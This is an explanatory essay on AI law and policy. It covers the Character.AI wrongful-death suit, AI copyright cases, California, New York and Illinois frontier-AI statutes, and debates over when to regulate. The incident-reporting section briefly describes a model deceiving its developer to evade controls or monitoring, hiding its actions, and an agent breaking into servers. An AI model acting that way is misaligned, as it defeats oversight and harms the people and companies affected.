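In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of exchanges with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that runs it, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She argued that the service lacked adequate safeguards and had encouraged her son to harm himself.

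The company mainly argued in its defence that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce. American courts have usually rejected claims that a film, song or game caused a death, partly because liability would discourage people from publishing. A manufacturer has no such protection if it sells a dangerously designed machine. The case therefore depended on whether the chatbot was more like a publication or a product, a question that Section 230 does not resolve.

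In the spring of 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit continue. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. On this approach, whether a chatbot counts as a product depends on which part of it caused the harm. Judges had drawn a similar line for Snapchat's speed filter. The line is harder to draw for a chatbot because a developer shapes the design and the words through the same training. If a chatbot keeps a distressed teenager talking, a lawyer could describe that as a design defect or as expression.

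The parties then agreed to settle, though Chelle and Ahmad recorded in April 2026 that the settlement was not yet final. The agreement meant that no jury would decide whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court would review Conway's order. Lawyers can still cite the order in similar suits, such as the one the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, brought against OpenAI in 2025, but judges in those suits don't have to follow it.

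### What a settlement does to precedent

A settlement binds only the parties who sign it. If they settle before a judge rules, other courts have no ruling to cite. A trial judge's existing order usually survives a settlement, but no higher court will correct it or make it binding law. Sometimes a party asks the judge to withdraw a ruling as part of the deal, as Prodigy did without success.

Commentators sometimes give settlements more authority than they have. The employer in *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* settled, so no judge decided whether employers are responsible when software screens out older applicants. Jamison and Chelle write that the case sent a clear message that they are. They are probably right about the law, but that follows from the discrimination statutes, not the settlement.

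Settlements also affect which disputes end in a ruling. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that a company expecting many similar lawsuits can settle the ones it is likely to lose and fight the ones it is likely to win. A grieving parent has one case and little reason to refuse a good offer for the sake of future plaintiffs. Over time, published decisions may therefore favour companies more than the underlying disputes would justify. An early ruling for a plaintiff, like Conway's, can have the opposite effect by encouraging others to sue.

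The large, widely covered copyright suits over training data show that high stakes do not guarantee an answer either. In June 2025 the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court reviewed either half of the ruling. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs might often win. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, decided in February 2025, the court ruled against the AI company, but Ross's legal search tool did not generate text. The judge let Ross appeal before trial, giving a higher court an early chance to rule on fair use.

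## AI defaults being set outside the courts

A settlement can leave copyright law as unclear as before, but a number in a statute applies to every company the statute covers from the day it takes effect. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most advanced AI models, called *frontier* models. A few technical definitions in those laws determine which developers have duties and what counts as fulfilling them.

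### Compute thresholds

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which an AI model falls under a rule. California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, each a single step of arithmetic. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes in this total the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes later. The law does not cover a company that only lightly fine-tunes someone else's model, because it applies only to developers that have themselves used that much computation.

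The number came from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023, and it was to apply until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. The European Union chose 10²⁵ for its AI Act, which presumes that a model above that threshold poses "systemic risk". Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at either number. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policymakers used training compute as a proxy for some mixture of capability, potential misuse and later harm.

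In 2023, outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The European threshold therefore covered the leading model of the day, while the American threshold was higher than any released model had reached, much as the 14-day limit on embryo research was beyond what laboratories could then do. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, but California put the same threshold into law eight months later.

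A common rule of thumb shows how the threshold works. Training takes roughly six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token, or piece of text, in its training data. Suppose a large company trains two models with 500 billion parameters each:

- **Model A** learns from 32 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.2 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations.
- **Model B** learns from 34 trillion tokens, which takes 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations.

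Models A and B would probably be almost equally capable, but California requires a published report and incident reporting only for B. If the company then uses another 5 × 10²⁴ operations for reinforcement learning on A, A's total reaches 1.01 × 10²⁶ and the requirements apply to it too. Both models are far above the European threshold.

Better training methods weaken the threshold. If they halved the computation needed each year, a model as capable as B would take about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, roughly a quarter of California's limit. The law also doesn't count the computation used to run a model after training. If A ran for ten times as long as B on each hard problem, it might give better answers and still be exempt. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, and the statute does not specify whether the computation that produced this output counts.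 As computing gets cheaper, more companies can cross the fixed threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier.

The case for a fixed compute threshold is mainly practical. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and so knows which rules will apply. Test results are available only after training and user numbers only after release, too late to trigger duties about how the model is trained. Methods for measuring compute are fairly well established, and a data centre operator may be able to check a developer's figure. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute could serve as an easy-to-apply first filter but that legislators should not use it alone.

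### The $500 million revenue line

California added a second test, based on revenue. A "large frontier developer" must have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

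Legislators wanted to avoid burdening small companies, and revenue is easy to check from existing accounts. Counting affiliates' revenue also stops a rich parent company from avoiding the rules by using a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing has no revenue. The test is also slow for this industry, because a company that passes $500 million in March does not become "large" until the following January.

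Bommasani and colleagues had advised against general measures of company size because these could miss small companies with influential models, such as China's DeepSeek, and catch big companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. California's combination of tests leaves the first problem unsolved but fixes the second, because a supermarket chain that has not trained a frontier model is exempt whatever its revenue.

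### What counts as an incident

California gives developers 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed California's 15 days, but legislators held out for the shorter period, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's begins when the developer discovers an incident. In the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Suppose engineers find logs on 1 March suggesting that a model has been hiding its actions, and confirm it on 20 March. If the logs justify a reasonable belief, New York's deadline is 4 March. In California, the company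 could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 March and had until 4 April. A shorter deadline warns officials earlier but leaves the company less time to rule out a false alarm. All three states require notice to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The three laws recognise the same four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and death or injury results.
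- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of a few listed causes, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

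Only the last kind of incident requires no harm. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model and nobody got hurt, the theft would not be a reportable incident. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers and did $10 million of damage would usually fall outside the definition too. California's legislators used a broader definition, which includes property damage, in the part of the same act that determines which employees have whistleblower protection.

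There is a good argument for starting with narrow criteria for which incidents must be reported. Bommasani and colleagues found that broad criteria in other fields had sometimes buried important reports among trivial ones. But they also wanted agencies to review the criteria often and have enough authority to widen them. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer every year, but it is not required to review the definition of an incident.

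### Safety frameworks that developers write themselves

Large developers must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how they protect model weights and how they manage risks from models they use only internally. Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and responses, and must then follow the framework it wrote. Breaking the framework can cost up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

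This is codification in the sense used for Section 230 and software copyright. California's legislators noted that the major developers already published such frameworks "as an industry best practice", though not all of them disclosed enough. They also let developers put the required facts about a new model in a *system card*, which many companies already released with their models.

A developer can change its framework at any time without official approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that had promised to stop training at a certain level of risk could therefore remove the promise before reaching that level. The penalties also give companies a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one. Prodigy's published guidelines similarly helped to make it liable as a publisher.

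If legislators wrote the tests themselves, they would have to guess which ones would still be useful in two years. Letting developers write the frameworks avoids that guess, and publishing them lets outsiders compare companies. Bommasani and colleagues thought these frameworks might eventually lead to agreement on which risks to measure and how.

Following a framework will probably not protect a developer sued over an injury. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported American decisions involving technologies from railways to digital platforms, and found that courts almost never treated compliance with a standard as conclusive and rarely treated a breach as enough by itself. Standards usually come late in a technology's life, after engineers have learned from accidents what to avoid. AI standards are arriving before engineers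 have that experience, so Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat them as little more than evidence.

Legislators can give a standard more force. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company following an officially adopted standard meets the requirements the standard covers. One bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have shielded developers from liability for harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and met other conditions.

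### Who chooses and pays the auditor

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each large developer must have a yearly audit by an independent auditor that it chooses and pays, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise and can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. These terms are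 stricter than those in an earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, whose summary refers only to a "reputable third-party auditor".

The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the framework rules, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. An auditor that wants to be rehired also has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee is fixed. Public companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but since 2002 a federal board has inspected the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The Senate's text created no such board for AI auditors. Having developers pay does spare the state the cost of hiring scarce specialists.

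In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. There is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Like robots.txt, the accord depends on companies choosing to comply.

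By 31 January 2027 the companies are also due to write standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review whether they are keeping to the accord. Nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls should monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the American outlet Semafor. The companies are therefore hiring auditors before anyone has settled the scope of an AI safety audit, and the first firms they hire may decide much of it, a year before Illinois requires such an audit.

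*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for their next contract, but the government would have to recruit enough qualified people.

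### How the text spread

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill in 2025. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the compromise, legislators adopted much of the California text but kept several of their own provisions.

The similar wording leaves little doubt that text was borrowed. All three states define a frontier model by "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". All three count a model's deception as an incident only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and specify that a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property. New York made small edits, requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles"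 each topic, where California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" the topic.

Illinois borrowed from both California and New York, as Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) acknowledges. The Senate's text returned to California's wording, "approaches", but took New York's 72-hour deadline. It also copied New York's requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement naming first, second and third contacts, with a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

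The evidence for copying in Congress is weaker. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 combined risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that varied by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Illinois law has the same structure, but by then these ideas were already familiar.

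Because the three states' laws share text, a company can prepare one framework and adapt it for each state, which makes compliance cheaper. But a mistake in the shared text is also repeated in each state. For example, the theft of a model's weights doesn't have to be reported in any of the three unless someone is hurt, and all three legislatures would have to act to change that.

### Who could change these rules

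Some of these defaults are much easier to change than others, as the table shows. The last column includes some inferences about how companies are likely to respond.

| Default | Who could change it, and how | What companies have built around it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations (states) | Each legislature, by amending its law; California's Department of Technology gives yearly advice, first due by 1 January 2027 | Compute estimates, which developers already make for their budgets, now also show which laws apply |
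| 10²⁵ operations (EU) | The European Commission, by a delegated act that Parliament or the Council can block; it can also designate models on other grounds, such as their number of business users | Compliance programmes for models above the line |
| $500 million in revenue | Each legislature; the Californian review covers this line too | Little beyond ordinary accounts |
| 15 days or 72 hours | Each legislature; state agencies can also accept an equivalent federal reporting rule | Reporting procedures, which a company can simplify by using 72 hours everywhere |
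| Content of safety frameworks | The developer, by publishing a new version with reasons | Internal tests and system cards, many of them older than the laws |
| Illinois audits | The Illinois legislature | Preparations for 2028 |
| White House accord | The companies and the administration, by agreement | New safety teams and contracts with auditors |

New York's regulator has more discretion than California's. It can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, but it cannot change the thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a way to adjust a measure's value and to replace the measure if it stopped being useful. California's yearly review can recommend such changes, but only the legislature can make them.

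Congress could replace all the state rules at once. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have overridden them temporarily. Hashim and colleagues point out that, by December, none of the three leading bills would have overridden stronger state laws. A federal definition could still spread to the states without overriding their laws, because California's Department of Technology must align its advice with any federal definition that fits the purposes of the state's act.

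## Deciding which AI disputes deserve attention, and when to act

Three American states adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations before anyone knew how much training computation makes a model dangerous. If legislators wait for that evidence before revising the number, companies may already have organised their work around it. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. At first, people can control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

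Collingridge thought control was possible. He advised people to keep several technical options open, choose designs that tolerate mistakes, and above all prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

The dilemma is also less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety risks, points out that a new technology often does harm in familiar ways. A new factory process still emits chemicals scientists understand. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they acted, but they did catch up. Collingridge saw nuclear power as an especially clear case of his dilemma, yet it has killed far fewer people than its critics expected. Engineers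 could build in several layers of protection, and a few expert organisations ran the plants.

According to the article, risks are hardest to manage when their cause is newly identified, when they depend on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a broad and poorly defined capability. General-purpose AI fits the last two descriptions well. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, which should make supervision easier. Catching up works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible, according to the same article.

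### The case for acting early

Bommasani and colleagues advised California to act while an early "policy window" is open. Their main example is internet security. Engineers designed the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1976 a computing journal reported 339 computer-related crimes from a single year and warned that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure easily, but little changed.

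In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 hacking law that Amazon later used against Perplexity. The conviction did not fix the weaknesses his program had exposed, and by the time the internet opened to business, it was too late to secure its foundations. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that when nobody makes rules in advance, they get made through litigation, which is "reactive and piecemeal".

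The internet security example in The California Report on Frontier AI Policy is less useful for AI than it first appears. Experts had warned about internet security for years, so ignorance was not the main obstacle to action. With AI, as the report acknowledges, experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are. The report's three main case studies, on the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels, are also all cases in which delay turned out badly, so they cannot show how often early action would have been a mistake.

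Early action also favours those who take part in the first discussions. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach cites the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that people have the most choice about a technology when they first introduce it. If Winner is right, the companies that dominate the first hearings have the most to gain from a quick decision.

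### The case for restraint

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that most new technologies need no new statutes because the general law of negligence, fraud and contract can deal with them case by case. When passenger lifts spread in the nineteenth century, courts applied the ordinary rule that people must take reasonable care. Legislatures added detailed statutes anyway. New York barred women from operating lifts before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

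He gives three main reasons for leaving such matters to the courts. First, legislators cannot gather the local, scattered knowledge they would need to write good detailed rules, an argument he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Second, large companies influence new rules and can better afford to comply with them. The small social network Bluesky, for example, withdrew from Mississippi after the state required platforms to verify users' ages. Third, detailed statutes are hard to repeal.

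The hacking law is his best evidence that an early rule can itself be the lasting mistake. Congress passed it in the 1980s to address a fairly narrow problem. As computers became part of ordinary life, prosecutors and companies stretched it to cover much more. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the government used it against a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons, when he was allowed to use it only for work. The Supreme Court rejected the government's reading of the law six to three, after lower courts had disagreed for years. Bommasani and colleagues use the Morris prosecution to show what happens without early rules, but Morris was prosecuted under this same law, which Congress arguably wrote too early.

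Dickinson's confidence in judges is harder to accept. Judge-made rules can also be hard to change, as *ProCD* shows. He also wants innovation to proceed until it demonstrably causes harm, with the courts awarding compensation afterwards. That works for a wrong answer about an air fare, but much less well if the harm is too large for any company to pay for. He replies that past fears about new technologies proved exaggerated, but his examples are largely printing, novels, comic books and lifts, and a comic book could not have caused a disaster on the scale that the state AI laws are meant to prevent.

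Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) proposes a middle course based on the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Congress would regulate how dominant companies behave, not the details of their technology, and would give an expert agency continuing authority to adapt. The FCC carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions under the 1996 Act. But in 2025 a court used definitions in the same Act to end the FCC's power to decide how broadband is classified. Even an agency that Congress has told to adapt can do so only within the courts' reading of the statute.

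### The law that lawsuits produce

Relying on courts also means relying on whoever decides to sue. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) examined 14 private lawsuits over generative AI pending in the United States in October 2023. Most concerned copyright, and most were in the federal court for northern California. Many of the plaintiffs were established authors, artists or large companies. People who have lost privacy but no money have less reason to sue, and judges often dismiss their claims. In a suit against the software platform GitHub, the judge rejected the privacy claims because the plaintiffs had not identified the private information at issue.

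The available remedies also influence the result. A developer cannot easily remove one author's work from a trained model and may have to retrain the model. A judge who sides with the author may therefore have to choose between leaving the model largely unchanged and issuing an order that severely disrupts the company's business.

Lawsuits can reveal useful information, but companies can often avoid disclosing it. When OpenAI tried to move the *Walters* defamation case to federal court, the judge told it to identify the members of the companies in its ownership structure, and OpenAI gave up the attempt instead. Companies can also keep information private by settling a case.

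Solow-Niederman wants more kinds of people to bring lawsuits, and in more places, so that no single early ruling dominates. She also suggests that the first judges to consider a new technical question should rule narrowly.

Many more lawsuits have been filed since, with disappointing results. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies, and those suits had still not settled whether training on copyrighted text is lawful. The *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in 2023, had produced more than 1,300 docket entries by May 2026 and was still far from a trial-court decision. Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of 2026.

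Wilf-Townsend argues that this delay favours AI companies in copyright disputes. Four technology companies planned to spend about as much on AI in 2026 as Sweden's economy produces in a year, and few judges would want to put that investment at risk over a debatable reading of copyright law. In other fields, delay can discourage the use of AI. Hospitals, for example, may avoid useful AI tools because they do not know when they would be liable. He recommends agency rules, clear safe harbours, outside auditors and faster court procedures.

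His argument about reliance is plausible but not certain. The Supreme Court restricted gene and software patents despite decades of investment, though much less money was involved. Courts can also move quickly when someone asks for a temporary order. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, for example, reached an appeals ruling in nine months. Agencies aren't reliably faster, as the long effort to revise the American rules on engineered crops shows. How quickly a body can decide, and then correct itself, seems to matter more than whether it is a court.

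### A way to rank disputes

An organisation with two lawyers cannot follow every AI case and standards meeting. None of these authors offers a way to choose among them. The following method is original to this comparison, and nobody has tested it. It multiplies four estimates:

priority = S × C × R × E

- S is the stakes if the rule spreads, from 0 to 100.
- C is the chance that others copy the rule.
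- R is the cost of reversing it later, from 1 (a committee can change it at its next meeting) to 10 (many countries must amend a treaty).
- E is the chance that effort now changes the rule.

Because the estimates are multiplied, one very low estimate can eliminate a dispute. If nobody can influence a rule, the lawyers should work on something else, even if the rule is extremely important.

In one invented dispute, a customer sues over a chatbot's wrong answer, and a small court must decide whether a disclaimer protects the company. In a second invented dispute, a standards committee must decide what an AI agent should do when a website's owner has stated no preference about agents. The committee's choice would affect more people than the court's and be harder to reverse, but company engineers dominate the meetings.

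| Dispute | S | C | R | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot disclaimer | 40 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Default for agents | 60 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.1 | 21.6 |
| Default for agents, with an ally on the committee | 60 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.2 | 43.2 |

The court case narrowly ranks first. If the organisation finds one committee member willing to put forward its proposal, and this raises the proposal's chance of success from 10% to 20%, the default moves well ahead. The order changes at about 11%, and nobody can estimate such a chance to the nearest percentage point. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the score could be wrong by a factor of 16. The method can therefore distinguish a score of 5 from one of 500, but not 20 from 25.

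The score has other weaknesses. C and R partly measure the same thing, because a widely copied rule is usually harder to reverse. The score also leaves out the cost of acting, though an organisation could divide by it. And it would probably have missed some of the historical cases, since few people in 1948 would have expected a complaint about a telephone cup to produce a rule that others copied. The score is mainly useful for making people write down their guesses, so that they can see which one they disagree about.

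### Whether to act now or wait

A high score does not mean that the best time to act is now. Suppose a strict rule would do 10 units of good if people's fears about a technology are right, and 10 units of harm if they are wrong. The chance that the fears are right is 60%. If legislators wait until they know, they have only a 30% chance of still being able to pass the rule. Ignoring any harm done while they wait, the expected results are:

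- **A permanent rule now:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Waiting:** 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.8.
- **A rule now that ends if the fears prove wrong, after doing 2 units of harm:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2.

The permanent rule and waiting are almost equal in value, and small changes in the assumptions reverse their ranking. If legislators would have a 50% chance of passing the rule later, waiting is worth 3 and beats the permanent rule. Bommasani and colleagues worry that the chance of passing it later will be small, while Dickinson doubts that the fears are right. But even if the fears have only a 40% chance of being right, the correctable rule is worth 2.8, compared with 1.2 for waiting and −2 for a permanent rule.

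This example illustrates Collingridge's advice with numbers, and it assumes that the rule ends when it should. If legislators keep a mistaken rule, the third option has the same result as the first.

### Tools for influencing a rule

The cheapest way to influence a court is usually to file a *friend-of-the-court brief*, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. The main expense is lawyers' time. In *Van Buren*, the law professor Orin Kerr filed one warning against treating every breach of a website's terms as a crime. The Supreme Court borrowed his examples, writing that the government's reading would criminalise "everything from embellishing an online-dating profile to using a pseudonym on Facebook". But someone who files a brief cannot add a claim, appeal a bad result or stop the parties from settling. Briefs are also most common in appeals that already attract attention,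 so an organisation that wants to influence a minor dispute has to find it first.

A *test case* gives an organisation more control, because it can choose the facts and the court. It also costs far more, can take years and may fail. Thaler's attempt to register a picture made by a machine ended with an appeals ruling against him, which is harder to overcome than the Copyright Office's original refusal. The organisation may not control how the case ends either, since its lawyers must respect a client's wish to settle. Funding cases that bring in little money, such as those about privacy harms, would help with the imbalance that Solow-Niederman describes.

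Either side can also ask the judge for a *narrow ruling*. Solow-Niederman cites a 2018 decision on phone location records, in which the Supreme Court repeated an old warning that courts facing new inventions should not "embarrass the future". A narrow ruling limits the damage if the judge has misunderstood the technology, but everyone else must guess what the law is or bring another case. Later readers may also ignore the ruling's limits.

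### Tools for keeping a rule reversible

Under a *sunset clause*, a rule expires unless its supporters get it renewed. They may well succeed, as they did with the Federal Radio Commission's one-year powers. An expiry date also makes companies reluctant to invest, brings lobbyists back at every renewal and may end a good rule because the legislature is deadlocked.

A *review date* requires officials to look at the rule again but doesn't require anyone to change it, so a good rule is safer and a bad one is more likely to survive. California's yearly review of its AI definitions works this way. A review mainly takes up officials' time, and legislators may file the report and do nothing. It is more useful if the statute states in advance what evidence would justify a change, such as models below the compute threshold passing the same dangerous-capability tests as models above it.

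*Adjustable thresholds* let an agency change a number without a new statute. NIH used this kind of freedom to relax its limits on genetic experiments. But an agency can also use it to loosen a rule under pressure from industry, and companies find it harder to plan when the number can change. Dickinson adds that American agencies face so much procedure and litigation that they often avoid making rules at all.

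A legislature can also require "reasonable care" instead of setting a number. Montana tried something similar from 1995 to 1998, when it judged speeding by a standard of reasonableness. Such a standard never needs updating, but most drivers prefer a posted limit because they know what the law requires before they set off.
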